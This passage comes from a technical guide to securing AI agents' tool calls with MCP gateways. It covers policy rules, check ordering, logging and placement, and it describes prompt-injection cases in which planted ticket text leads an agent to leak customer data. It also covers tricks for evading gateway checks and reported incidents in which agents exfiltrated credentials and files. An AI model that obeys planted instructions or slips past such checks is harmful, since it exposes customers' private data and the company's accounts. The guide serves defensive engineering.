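7. It scans the result before the client receives it, and replaces a full card number with a placeholder.
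8. It writes a log entry, which it also does for calls it refuses.

Every product has its own language for policies. In an invented one, the rule about customers' records might look like this:

```yaml
- name: own-tickets-only
  server: customer-db
  tool: get_customer
  allow_if: arguments.customer_id in open_customers(caller.user)
  otherwise: deny
```

Here `open_customers` stands for a lookup in the ticket system that returns the customers whose open tickets belong to that employee. The gateway does this lookup itself instead of relying on a ticket number from the model.

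The call for the customer in ticket 4812 succeeds. If a planted sentence then leads the model to request someone else's record, the gateway refuses and logs the attempt:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-24T09:14:07Z",
  "user": "employee-207",
  "client": "SupportDesk",
  "server": "customer-db",
  "tool": "get_customer",
  "arguments": { "customer_id": "90417" },
  "decision": "deny",
  "rule": "own-tickets-only",
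  "reason": "caller has no open ticket for this customer"
}
```

The rule fails if employee 207 also has an open ticket from customer 90417, because the gateway then returns the record. But the rule still reduces what a planted instruction can reach from the whole database to the records of perhaps a dozen customers.

The agent also has to learn that its call failed. With agentgateway, the client receives an ordinary tool result marked as an error, with a message that the administrator can write. The model reads this message and may try again with another number or another tool. A good message includes a contact whom the employee can ask for access, but doesn't list the customers or tools that would have worked.

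The exchange of credentials also makes the gateway harder to bypass. If only the gateway can obtain a credential for the database server, an agent that connects to the server directly can't sign in. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from Tuskira that keeps credentials out of agents' configuration and checks every tool call against a profile.

### The order of the checks

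Microsoft's specification sets the order in which a gateway checks a call. The gateway first refuses calls to any tool on a list of forbidden tools. If the company has also listed permitted tools, the gateway refuses calls to any others. It then requests approval for calls to tools marked as sensitive, and refuses them if the company hasn't set up a way to ask. Finally, it counts the call against the agent's rate limit, so it may ask a person to approve a call and then refuse it because the agent has reached that limit.

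According to agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails*, the gateway first validates the client's token and selects the servers that the caller may reach. It then runs guardrails, which are checks that can read and change the call's arguments. After the guardrails, it applies an authorization rule, which can read the tool's name but not its arguments. A company that sends arguments to an outside service for inspection may therefore pay to inspect calls that the authorization rule then refuses, and the service still receives their contents. Agentgateway doesn't repeat the authentication if a guardrail changes a request, so a company should let guardrails change arguments but never anything that identifies the caller.

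In both designs the gateway can also stop a result on its way back, but by then the server has already run the tool. This is good enough for `get_customer`, where the aim is to keep a card number away from the model, but not for `send_email`, because the customer already has the email. For tools that change something or send something out, the gateway has to make the important checks before it forwards the call.

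### Four kinds of check

Checks differ in how much of a message they read, and the ones that read more generally cost more and make more mistakes:

| What the check reads | Example | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and tool name | Only supervisors may use the refund tool | Very low | Allows a permitted tool with harmful arguments |
| Structure of the arguments | `customer_id` has five digits | Low, but someone has to maintain the schemas | Allows a valid number that belongs to the wrong customer |
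| Patterns in the text | Card numbers, access keys | Under 1 ms per check | Misses rewording and encoding, flags harmless text |
| Meaning, judged by a model | Whether a ticket contains instructions to the agent | 50 to 200 ms per check, often with a fee | Misses some attacks and blocks some ordinary calls |

The two times come from agentgateway's *About guardrails* and are the project's own planning figures for traffic between an application and a model, not independent measurements. If they also hold for tool calls, having a model check the arguments and the result of each call would add between 0.3 and 1.2 seconds to a ticket with three calls, which an employee would hardly notice. In the GitHub workflow that Kearns described, where the model made 342 searches in one run, the same checks would add between half a minute and more than two minutes.

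Identity and tool names are the easiest to check reliably. A rule in agentgateway's expression language could read:

```text
mcp.tool.target != "refunds" || (has(jwt.roles) && "supervisor" in jwt.roles)
```

This rule allows every tool that isn't on the refund server, and allows the refund tools only if the caller's token lists the supervisor role. It gives the same result each time, so any error comes from the rule itself or an out-of-date list of roles.

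Argument checks are almost as predictable. In Microsoft's specification, one server component limits the arguments to 1 MB, removes any argument that isn't in the tool's schema, and logs the removal. Removing an argument is less disruptive than refusing the call, but it can change what the call does. Suppose the database server adds a `region` argument and the gateway still has the old schema. The gateway would drop the region, and the server might return customers from every country. Refusing the call seems safer for tools that return private data.

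Pattern checks suit secrets and numbers with a fixed format. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others using the Luhn checksum. Version 1.6 of agentgateway added a check of this digit to its built-in card pattern. Only one in ten random numbers of the right length passes, so the gateway should mistake far fewer order numbers for cards.

Personal data is harder, because an agent often needs it. Microsoft's specification requires the gateway to scan results for five things: markers that imitate a model's system instructions, phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions, leaked credentials, personal data, and web addresses that appear to send data out. Email addresses count as personal data, and the gateway blocks any flagged result by default. Almost every customer record contains an email address, so the support agent could look up almost no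 one. The company would have to write its own scanner for this tool, or log flagged results without blocking them, which would also let through the results it wanted to stop.

Patterns are weakest against planted instructions because these can be written in any language and any wording. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner missed more than half of their attacks in tool definitions, and a stranger writing a ticket has at least as much freedom in wording as a publisher writing a tool definition.

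A model that checks the meaning of text can recognise an instruction it has never seen before, but it also blocks some harmless work. At the rates Anthropic reported for its two-stage approver in Claude Code, a company that handles a thousand tickets a day, with three calls each, would see about 12 wrongful blocks a day. The approver's stricter first stage alone would produce about 255. These figures are only a rough guide to a gateway, because the approver judges an agent's actions rather than the text in tool results.

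A company can combine the four kinds of check so that the slow ones run only where they are worth the delay. The gateway might check identity and arguments on every call, look for secrets in everything the agent sends out, and use a model to check only text that strangers can write. The support agent would then need one model check per ticket instead of six.

### Calls that are dangerous only in sequence

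Rules that check each call separately can miss an attack like the one through ticket 4812, because they may permit every call in it. Posta (2026) argues in *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* that a gateway should therefore record earlier calls and give this history to the software that applies the policy. He draws on Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), a design by Hermano Errico that Microsoft's toolkit implements.

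With the history, the gateway can block an email to an outside address if the agent has just read private customer data. It can also allow a call it would normally block, such as deleting records after the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. When the history isn't enough to decide, the gateway suspends the call and asks a person. A company could use such a gateway to apply the tainted-session rule to hosts whose code it can't change.

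The gateway must first determine which calls belong together. Since the July 2026 revision, it can no longer rely on a session identifier. It can still group calls by employee, application and trace, but a client may omit the trace, and one employee may have two agents working at once. If the gateway puts all of an employee's calls in one group, a single ticket from a stranger restricts everything she does that day. If the groups are too small, the ticket and the email it led to may end up in different groups.

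To judge whether a deletion fits the user's request, the gateway also needs the request itself, which never passes between the client and the server. Posta therefore has agentgateway also handle the traffic between the host and the model, which contains the employee's words. He leaves the remaining moments, such as the agent's start and its final answer, to code from Microsoft's toolkit that runs inside the agent. He points out that this code is technically in an untrusted place, so the company should keep the history and the final decision in the gateway.

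### Tool names in HTTP headers

Before July 2026, a gateway had to parse the JSON body of a request to find out which tool the client was calling. Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires clients that use HTTP to repeat the method and the tool's name in headers, the short fields that precede the body of a web request. A server can also mark arguments that the client must copy into further headers. If the database server had marked an argument called `region`, the client's request would look like this, with the metadata block omitted:

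```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: get_customer
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Param-Region: eu
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":5,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"get_customer",
           "arguments":{"customer_id":"31882","region":"eu"}}}
```

An ordinary load balancer can now send requests about European customers to a server in Europe, and a rate limiter can count calls to `get_customer`, even if neither supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In proposing this change, the MCP project objected that such equipment had to decrypt requests and parse the whole body. The headers remove only the need for parsing, because HTTPS encrypts headers together with the body and a gateway still has to decrypt a request to read the tool's name.

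The headers also create a new risk because they repeat information from the body. Suppose a client sends `get_customer` in the header and `delete_customer` in the body. A gateway that checks only the header would let the request through, and the server would then delete the record if it used only the body. The Model Context Protocol project requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers don't match it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the server returns HTTP status 400 with a dedicated error code, -32020, and the body remains authoritative.

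A planted instruction can't normally cause such a mismatch, because the model chooses only the tool and the arguments, and a correctly working client writes both copies from that choice. The risk comes from a faulty or hostile client, or from someone who has stolen a token and writes requests by hand. In these cases, the gateway depends on the server to compare the two copies. A company that bases permissions on headers should send a mismatched request to each of its servers and confirm that they reject it. Alternatively, it can have the gateway compare the copies itself, which requires parsing the body.

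Servers built for earlier versions don't implement the rule and will probably ignore the extra headers. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that programs built with the official TypeScript kit use the new version only if their developers opt in. A gateway that handles both old and new traffic therefore needs to read the tool's name from the body of older requests. A gateway can also reject older traffic. According to Agent Security Index's *Best Open-Source MCP Gateways in 2026* (2026), Microsoft MCP Gateway accepts only clients that use the July 2026 version.

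A gateway that authorizes calls on headers alone does not check their content. The header `Mcp-Name: send_email` is the same for a reply to a customer and for an email that sends fifty customers' details to a stranger. The server, not the gateway, decides which arguments appear in headers, and an email server's author may leave out the recipient. There is good reason to do so, because intermediaries often log headers and customers' addresses would end up in those logs. The required headers also apply only to requests. A sentence planted in ticket 4812 arrives in the body of a response, so a gateway that reads only headers cannot find it.

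### What gateways do by default

An installed gateway may not inspect everything. A tool result can pass a gateway on two routes, first from the server to the client and then from the host to the model as part of the context. Products often have separate checks for the two routes. *AISIX 1.0.0*, a vendor's post about another gateway, warns that rules attached to a model don't apply to MCP calls, because an MCP call has no model.

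In agentgateway, the checks on the route to the model are called prompt guards. According to the project's documentation, prompt guards by default read the system prompt and the text of ordinary messages but skipped tool content, so a social security number in a tool result would have reached the model's provider unmasked. agentgateway's *Release notes* show that version 1.5 let administrators add tool content to these checks but excluded it by default. The notes for version 1.6 list no change to this default.

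Agent Security Index's *17 MCP gateways and scanners* (2026), a third-party listing, reports that version 1.7.0, released on 27 October 2026, makes prompt guards inspect tool outputs by default. If so, two companies with the same settings may have different protection because only one has upgraded. An upgrade may not help a company that has already listed what its guards should read, because the list replaces the default instead of adding to it. An administrator who lists only tool outputs therefore stops the guard from reading messages. The simplest way to find out what a guard covers is to have a test tool return an invented card number that passes the Luhn checksum and see whether the number reaches the model.

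Even then, the guard detects only what someone has configured it to detect. For example, a pattern for card numbers won't match an instruction planted in the same text.

Several other defaults can surprise an administrator:

- In Microsoft's specification, an empty list of permitted tools allows every tool. This sits oddly with the document's own principle that unknown agents start without access to any tool.
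- In agentgateway, a model's response that streams to the user in pieces skips the response guards unless an administrator turns on streaming checks. Even with those on, a guard that should mask something lets it through unchanged and records nothing, because the software can't rewrite text that is already on its way. The guard has to reject instead.
- Agentgateway has an audit mode, in which a guard only records what it finds. This is a sensible way to measure false alarms before blocking anything. But if the guard uses an outside service and that service fails, the guard still rejects the traffic unless an administrator has changed a separate setting.
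- Since version 1.5, agentgateway checks a token's audience whenever the company has specified one. If the company hasn't, it doesn't check the audience at all.

Both designs refuse a call when a check fails to run, which engineers call failing closed. This is the right choice for a tool that sends data out, though a broken policy service can then halt every agent in the company. Agentgateway lets an administrator set individual checks to allow the call instead, which may be acceptable for looking up public information. Microsoft's specification has one exception. If the gateway can't reach the public database of known vulnerabilities, it logs the error and returns an empty list. The specification calls this failing closed, but software that reads the list can't distinguish it from a report that found no vulnerabilities.

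The wording of a rule can also undo a safe default. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, explains that when a request exceeds the gateway's memory limit, a rule that needs the complete body fails to produce a result, and a failed "deny" rule doesn't block the request. "Deny if the text contains a card number" would therefore let an oversized request through, while "allow only if the text contains no card number" would stop it. Guan reports that before version 1.4.0 such rules silently checked only the first part of the body. Since version 1.6, agentgateway has answered MCP requests above its limit with an error.

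### What the log should record

In Microsoft's specification, each log entry for a call contains the time, the agent, the tool, the arguments, whether the gateway allowed the call, the reason, and any approval. The required fields don't include the employee or the server. If forty employees used the same support agent, an investigator couldn't tell from these entries whose session requested customer 90417. Two servers that both offer a tool called `search` would also look the same. A company that builds on this design should add both fields.

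The gateway writes a separate entry when it scans the result. The fields the specification lists for this entry don't include an identifier shared with the call's entry, so an investigator would have to match the two by time. This is unreliable when an agent makes several calls at once. Including the call's trace in both entries solves the problem.

Logs also need durable storage. Microsoft's design makes sending entries to an outside system optional, and one of its server components keeps only the latest 1,000 calls by default. At three calls per ticket, the record of ticket 4812 would disappear after about 330 more tickets. A copy outside the gateway also helps if an attacker breaks into the gateway and tries to delete the logs.

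Logging every check lets an investigator tell whether a guard examined a ticket and found no problem or never ran because of a configuration mistake. Since version 1.6, agentgateway has made a result available for every guard that ran, including those that allowed the content.

Complete arguments are the most useful part of the log and the most sensitive. A call to `get_customer` contains only a number, but a call to `send_email` contains everything the agent wrote to a customer. The gateway can store that text in the restricted archive and put only a reference in the general log, which many more people usually read.

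### Where to put the gateway

A company can run these checks in the agent's own code, on the employee's device, beside a server or at a central point through which all employees' calls pass:

| Place | What it can inspect | What it misses | What can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the host or agent | All of this agent's calls, including built-in functions, and the conversation | Other agents | A change to the agent's code or settings |
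| A separate program on the device | Local and remote MCP traffic that the host sends through it | The host's built-in functions | Software with the employee's permissions |
| Beside the server | Calls to this server from every client | Calls to all other servers | Another route to the server |
| A central point | Remote MCP traffic from every host that uses it | Local servers and direct connections | A host that connects directly |

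AWS describes checks in the agent's own code. A developer registers functions that run automatically when a user's message arrives, before a tool runs and after it returns a result. Each function sends the text to a checking service. The functions can work as easily for a tool that reads a local file as for a remote tool. But every team has to include them in every agent, and a company can't add them to a commercial host that doesn't support them.

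A check beside the server covers every caller, including agents that the company's administrators don't know about. It suits the customer database, because the team that runs the database knows which requests are normal. But this team sees only the part of an attack that reaches its database. The database's gateway would log that the agent opened a record, and the email server's gateway would log that the agent sent a message, but neither log would link the two actions.

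A central gateway can make that connection, and administrators maintain only one set of rules. It suits a company with many agents and mostly remote servers. *MCP Gateway Comparison* (Doerrfeld, 2026), a post from a company that sells a gateway, notes that most of the ten products it compares handle remote servers over HTTP. Someone has to turn a local server into a web service or put it in a container before such a gateway can inspect its calls.

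Without that work, calls to a local server never pass through a central gateway. The translation server in an employee's configuration file, for example, exchanges messages with her host without using the network. The host's use of its own functions for reading files or running commands doesn't pass through the gateway either. If the translation server opens a document and sends it to an outside address, the traffic crosses the network as an ordinary web connection rather than an MCP call, so a firewall might stop it but the MCP gateway wouldn't.

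Moving a local server to a company machine works for translation, because the server needs only the text in the call, but not for servers that read documents on the employee's laptop. For those, the company needs a program on the laptop, like the one Trail of Bits built for pinning definitions, and a sandbox that limits which files the server can open.

The support agent's three servers all run on company machines, so a central gateway can cover them. The company also has to block connections that bypass the gateway. The simplest way is to configure the ticket, database and email servers to accept connections only from the gateway, then test this by trying to reach each server from an ordinary employee's computer.

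## What inspection misses and what has to hold without it

Once the ticket, database and email servers accept connections only from the gateway, every call the support agent makes to them passes through it. The gateway will still let some harmful calls through, because it can inspect only the contents of each message, which often don't show whether the call is harmful.

### Harmful calls that look ordinary

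Suppose a ticket asks the company to send a customer's May invoices to her accountant. The agent writes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "office@accounts.example",
    "subject": "Invoices for May",
    "body": "As requested, here are the invoices for May. ..."
  }
}
```

The customer may have written the ticket and given her accountant's address, or a stranger may have written it in her name and given their own address. The call is identical in both cases. Its arguments fit the schema, the employee is allowed to send email, and the text is an ordinary business letter, so a better filter wouldn't help.

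InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, an engineer's account of using MCP for a multi-agent platform, also warns that a request can be well formed, valid and authenticated but still dangerous if the tool's meaning has changed since its approval.

A gateway may also lack information that another program has. An attack that the security company Noma Labs called DockerDash targeted Ask Gordon, an AI assistant from Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon*, the attack needed only one malicious label on a Docker image (the package from which a container starts). The assistant read the label as an instruction and passed it to Docker's MCP gateway, which carried it out. SecurityWeek reports that the gateway treated the assistant's requests as authorized by the user. As part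 of the fix, Docker made the assistant ask for confirmation before it runs an MCP tool, so the question now appears in the application where the user can answer it.

### Content the gateway doesn't read

Guan showed how an attacker could exploit the size limit in older versions of agentgateway, whose rules checked only the first part of a large request. He wrote a rule that refused any request containing a certain string, and the gateway blocked a short request that contained it. When he put a long, meaningless field before the string, the gateway forwarded the whole request, including the part the rule hadn't checked.

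Since version 1.4.0, agentgateway has given rules two separate values for each request. One contains the complete request and is unavailable if the request is too large. The other contains as much of the beginning as fits, which is enough to recognise a file type but not to rule out a forbidden value anywhere in the request. If an administrator uses the second value to check for forbidden values, the rule can miss any that appear later in the request, as rules could before 1.4.0.

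Streamed content poses a similar problem. If the gateway holds back a stream until it ends, the employee has to wait for the complete answer. If it checks and releases each piece separately, pattern matching will miss a card number split between two pieces. The gateway can catch the number by keeping the last few characters of each piece and checking them with the next piece, but a model that judges meaning may need several paragraphs.

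Even a gateway that reads a whole message may forward a different one. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026), an advisory on Envoy AI Gateway, describes a message that names one tool in the correct field and another in a field with the same name but a capital letter. Software that follows the standard ignores the capitalised field, but Envoy's gateway used it and wrote a new, valid message calling the second tool. A check before the gateway could therefore approve a harmless call while the server received a harmful one. The flaw, rated low severity (3.7 out of 10), mainly affects companies that put one checking program in front of another and assume that both read a message the same way. Version 0.6.0 fixes it.

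### Ten harmful calls in a million

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million calls, of which 10 are harmful. The detector catches 95 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
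| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 10,000 | about 10,010 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 989,990 | about 989,990 |

Of roughly 10,000 alerts, 9 or 10 are real. If the gateway blocks every flagged call, it stops nearly all the attacks but also blocks one in every hundred ordinary calls.

With a thousand tickets a day and three calls per ticket, the support desk would take about eleven months to make a million calls. It would get about 30 alerts a day, which one person could read. But that person would find a real attack only about once every five weeks, after dismissing about a thousand harmless calls in a row. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers were already missing dangerous commands more often after fifty prompts.

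Reducing false alarms would help much more than raising the detection rate, because even a perfect detector would catch only half a call more on average. At a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, there would be about 100 false alerts, and roughly one alert in eleven would be real.

The company can also check fewer calls. Suppose only 2,000 of the million calls send email to an address that isn't on file, and all 10 harmful calls are among them. Run on only those calls, the same detector would produce about 20 false alerts and 9 or 10 real ones. This works only if the company has correctly guessed how data would leave, so the other routes need their own restrictions.

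Applying the assumed 95 percent to each harmful call separately is also generous, because an attacker who finds one wording that the detector misses can use it in all ten calls. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers got past deployed guardrails by altering characters or by crafting text to evade the classifier.

### The gateway as a target

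A gateway also has faults of its own, and it regularly handles untrusted text. For older web services that don't support MCP, Agentgateway builds an ordinary web request from a tool call's arguments, for example by putting a customer number into the address. GCVE's *GHSA v2x6 wwfw r2rq* (2026) explains that the gateway didn't clean these values, so a crafted argument could add parameters or headers to the request. The service behind the gateway would then receive instructions outside the approved call's intended fields.

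A rule that `customer_id` must have five digits would have stopped this for customer numbers, but a free-text search field can't have such a rule. OSV's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) gives the flaw a medium rating of 4.9. Only companies that used the translation feature were at risk. Since version 0.12.0, the gateway has encoded the values and accepted only headers that the service's description declares. Guan says the researcher who reported the flaw found the same weakness in three other gateways, so it was probably an easy mistake to make.

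Guan found a more serious flaw in agentgateway, rated 8.1. He configured one route, to a sensitive server, to deny all traffic, and another, to a harmless server, to allow all traffic. A client could start a session on the sensitive route and then use its session identifier on the harmless one. The gateway applied the harmless route's rule but sent the call to the sensitive server. Version 1.4.0 checks that a session belongs to the server the request selects. The July 2026 protocol has no such sessions, but a gateway that still accepts older clients needs the check.

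Docker's MCP gateway had a flaw that turned a protective measure against its user. The gateway starts each server in a container, so that a hostile server can't reach the rest of the machine. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN648* (2026) reproduces Docker's advisory on the flaw, CVE-2026-55887, which works like this:

1. An attacker publishes a Docker image with a label that is supposed to describe the server.
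2. The label also contains settings for the container, such as which of the host's folders it may open and which user account it runs under.
3. The victim refers to the image, or uses a catalogue that has copied its details.
4. The gateway reads the settings along with the description and adds them to the command that starts the container, without checking them.
5. The container starts with access to the host's whole disk, and the attacker can run code there with full administrator rights.

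The gateway forbade programs in the container from gaining extra privileges, but this made no difference because the container already had them when it started. The flaw affects versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1 and is rated 8.7. Version 0.42.2 takes only descriptive fields from the label. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives 20 May 2026 as the date the flaw was reported to Docker, so Docker published its advisory within four weeks. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* lists an earlier critical flaw in the same gateway. Version 0.28.0 fixed that flaw but still has the newer one.

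Faults in access control are arguably worse, since access control is a gateway's most basic job. GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) describes how a caller could skip the session check in Kuadrant's gateway and choose any server connected to it. The only protection was a shared key whose default value was written in the program's code. The flaw is rated 9.1, and the advisory listed no fix in mid-June 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026) reports that any logged-in user of Obot's gateway who knew a server's identifier could call that server's tools, regardless of the access rules.

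These advisories describe possible attacks, not reported break-ins, and a long list of published flaws may also mean that a project has attracted careful reviewers. Still, the NSA's caution seems justified. In May 2026, it wrote that MCP-aware security proxies "remain limited and are still maturing", and it considers them a partial protection to be used with caution, especially where data is sensitive. Since then, according to Agent Security Index, Google's managed gateway became generally available in June and Red Hat's in October, and agentgateway 1.7.0 now blocks some connections to internal addresses, such as the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. General availability means that the vendor supports a product, but it is little evidence of how well the product resists attack.

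### Credentials in one place

A gateway that signs in to servers for its users keeps keys and tokens off employees' laptops but concentrates them in one place. An attacker who takes over the support agent's gateway can use any key or token it can obtain for the ticket system, the database and the mail provider, on behalf of every employee using it.

How the gateway stores its secrets therefore matters. Zero Day Initiative (2026) reports that the MCP configuration in Docker Desktop kept secrets in plain text, where any attacker who could already run a program on the machine could read them. Docker said the problem affected only a beta version.

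A company can limit the damage from a break-in at the gateway by giving it short-lived tokens, each valid for one server and one employee, instead of permanent keys with broad access. It can also run separate gateways for departments that have no reason to share data, so that someone who breaks into the support desk's gateway won't find payroll credentials there. Each extra gateway is more software to update, so this makes sense for a few large divisions but not for every team.

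### When a check can't run

A company also has to decide whether the gateway refuses or allows calls when a check is unavailable. Suppose the checking service is down 0.1 percent of the time, so about 1,000 of the million calls arrive during an outage. If the gateway refuses them, the company loses about 1,000 ordinary calls. If the gateway allows them, and the 10 harmful calls arrive at random times, the company should expect 0.01 harmful calls among them, so allowing them seems harmless.

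The calculation fails if an attacker can cause the outage. Someone who can overload the checking service, or make a message too large for it, will send the harmful call at that moment. The gateway should therefore always refuse messages that are too large to read, whatever it does during an ordinary outage.

While the inspection service is down, the gateway can let public lookups through and queue refunds and emails to new addresses, so the customer gets a late answer instead of none. It should also record which calls it let through unchecked, so that someone can examine them later.

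### When the model doesn't refuse

A planted instruction that gets past the gateway still works only if the model follows it. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and about 5 to 6 percent after 100 attempts in which the attacker could adapt. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these aren't current rates.

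Repetition alone could explain the increase. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed about 9.5 percent of the time. The success rate over many attempts is more useful to a company with a public support form, since a stranger can file a hundred tickets in an afternoon. The company can limit tickets per sender, but an attacker can get around the limit by using several addresses.

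Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from February 2026, when one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them.

This result comes from one carefully written prompt, so it isn't a general failure rate. The instruction also came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, so there was little unusual for a safeguard to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only restrictions in the environment could have helped, by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach and blocking the connection to the outside address.

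### Limits that work without reading the message

Claude Cowork sandboxes the code its agent writes in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. The user chooses which folders appear there. Her credentials stay outside, so a misled agent that looks for a credentials file won't find it there. For tools in general, the NSA recommends the operating system's isolation features, such as AppContainers on Windows and seccomp or SELinux on Linux.

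A sandbox is weaker if something can switch it off. Anthropic describes this weakness in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive instruction or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without protection. Cowork's first design had no component that could let a command bypass the sandbox. It also ran local MCP servers inside the virtual machine, but Anthropic later moved them out because they were hard to audit and some had to work with other programs on the computer. An employee who adds a translation server to Cowork therefore can't assume that the sandbox contains it.

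Isolation also hides activity from the company's own security staff, because the software that monitors employees' computers for attacks can't see into Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Egress control limits where data can go. The NSA suggests an ordinary filtering proxy with a list of specific addresses and methods, which is older and better understood than an MCP gateway. InfoQ gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server that let an attacker replace the name of a cloud resource with a web address. The server then contacted that address and sent it a token for the company's cloud account. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked the connection, and a token with narrow permissions would have given the attacker less access. However, InfoQ's sample rule lets the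 server reach every address in a large internal range, so a company that copies the rule should narrow it first.

Data can still leak through an address on the allowlist. In the Cowork leak, the agent found a key to the attacker's account in a malicious file and used it to upload the user's files through Anthropic's own service, whose address was permitted. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it permits everything that anyone can do at that address.

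Its repair was a small proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards requests only if they carry the machine's own session token. The proxy has to be there because only the virtual machine knows which token it received. At Anthropic's servers, the attacker's upload looks like a request from any other customer. A company can apply the same idea to its own rules by naming the account as well as the address:

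```yaml
server: translate
default: deny
allow:
  - host: api.translator.example
    method: POST
    path: /v1/translate
    account: company-main
```

Narrow permissions limit the damage from calls that go through. If the support agent may refund at most €50 at a time and €1,000 a day, a planted instruction can cost the company at most €1,000 a day. The refund server has to enforce these limits itself, because the model may not follow a limit written in its instructions. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to it. Read-only access prevents the agent from changing the records, but the agent can still leak them.

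Reversible actions give people time to notice a mistake. The database can keep the old version of every record the agent changes, and the company can hold each day's refunds until evening and then send them to the bank. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. The agent may still be able to overwrite a file with nonsense, so the company needs backups too. Nobody can reverse a disclosure, so a delay only helps if it comes before the data leaves the company.

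Even with all these limits, the support agent can still leak data in one obvious way, by email. Egress control has to let the email server reach the mail provider, and the same connection carries replies to customers and emails to strangers. The company can close most of this gap by having the email server send replies only to the address on the customer's file and save everything else as a draft for an employee. The server only has to compare two addresses, so it doesn't need to understand the email. The request about the accountant's invoices would produce a draft, and an employee could phone the customer before sending it.

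### Which layer can address which risk

The security community OWASP publishes a list of ten main risks for MCP. Krakauer and Schaad ask whether each risk is best addressed in the server's code, in a gateway or similar infrastructure around the servers, or only in the protocol itself. They also rate their confidence in the available controls. A control gets high confidence if a developer can test it and an attacker can bypass it only through a programming error.

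| Risk | Main layer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tokens and secrets | Server | High |
| Permissions that grow over time | Server | High |
| Weak authentication and authorization | Server | High |
| Tampered software packages | Server | Medium |
| Command injection | Server | Medium |
| Missing logs | Gateway | Medium |
| Servers the company doesn't know about | Gateway | Medium |
| Tool poisoning | Protocol | Low |
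| Planted instructions that redirect the agent | Protocol | Low |
| Too much data in the shared context | Protocol | Low |

So those who build and run servers can do a lot about seven of the ten. Command injection shows why the work often belongs in the server. InfoQ reports that in 13 of 30 MCP vulnerabilities from early 2026, user-controlled input reached a command line or an interpreter without validation. The developer can fix this by passing the values to the program separately, so the system never reads them as commands. A gateway could at best guess which values are dangerous.

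Krakauer and Schaad tested the framework on one company's file-transfer server. The team tried to tag untrusted content so that the model could tell it from instructions, but this failed because nothing in the protocol carries or recognises such tags. The team also dropped a plan to mask sensitive fields, because users needed them. The product had no gateway controls specific to MCP and left these to its customers, so the two gateway risks remain unaddressed unless a customer adds controls.

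The authors think that only a change to the protocol can resolve the last three risks. That seems too hopeful. A future version could label untrusted text, and hosts could act on the labels, but labels can't guarantee that the model follows only trusted instructions. Neither the protocol nor the deployment can rule out these risks with today's models.

The low ratings are also too pessimistic because the framework deliberately leaves out the host. A host can pin tool definitions or replace them with the company's own, which removes much of the danger of tool poisoning. It can also restrict a session once the agent has read text from a stranger, which limits what a planted instruction can achieve. In addition, the ratings describe how well a control prevents an attack, so they don't reflect the value of a sandbox or spending limit after prevention has failed.

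The evidence is thin because it comes from a single server and from researchers who took part in the project. They say anyone who uses their four questions will reach the same ratings, but they report no trial in which independent analysts did so.

### What a gateway is still good for

Supporters of gateways can accept all of this and still recommend one. In *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways*, written for the gateway vendor Zuplo, nate (2026) bases the argument mainly on functions that don't involve judging text. A gateway can hide a server's destructive tools, reject a token meant for another server, keep credentials away from the agent and record every call. Microsoft gives similar reasons for placing its own remote MCP servers behind one gateway, where it can authenticate callers, limit traffic and keep logs.

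This is a good argument, and the base-rate problem doesn't weaken it, because a gateway that removes `delete_customer` from the agent's tool list blocks every call to that tool and raises no false alarms. InfoQ gives the gateway only a partial role in two of its four layers of control, but also calls it essential for authentication, policy and audit.

nate goes too far in using Anthropic's experience as evidence for MCP gateways. In the test with the employee, Claude Code was to read a file and send it straight to an outside address. In the Cowork leak, the agent uploaded files to Anthropic's service. In Anthropic's account, neither leak went through an MCP server, so an MCP gateway would have had nothing to check. nate concedes that a gateway contains only the traffic that passes through it, and that protecting files is the sandbox's job.

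Anthropic also found that established isolation software held up while its own custom proxy failed. nate takes this as a reason to buy a gateway instead of building one. A company that buys one avoids writing its own login code, but Docker's and Kuadrant's ready-made gateways had flaws too. Virtual machines have been attacked and repaired for many more years than any MCP gateway.

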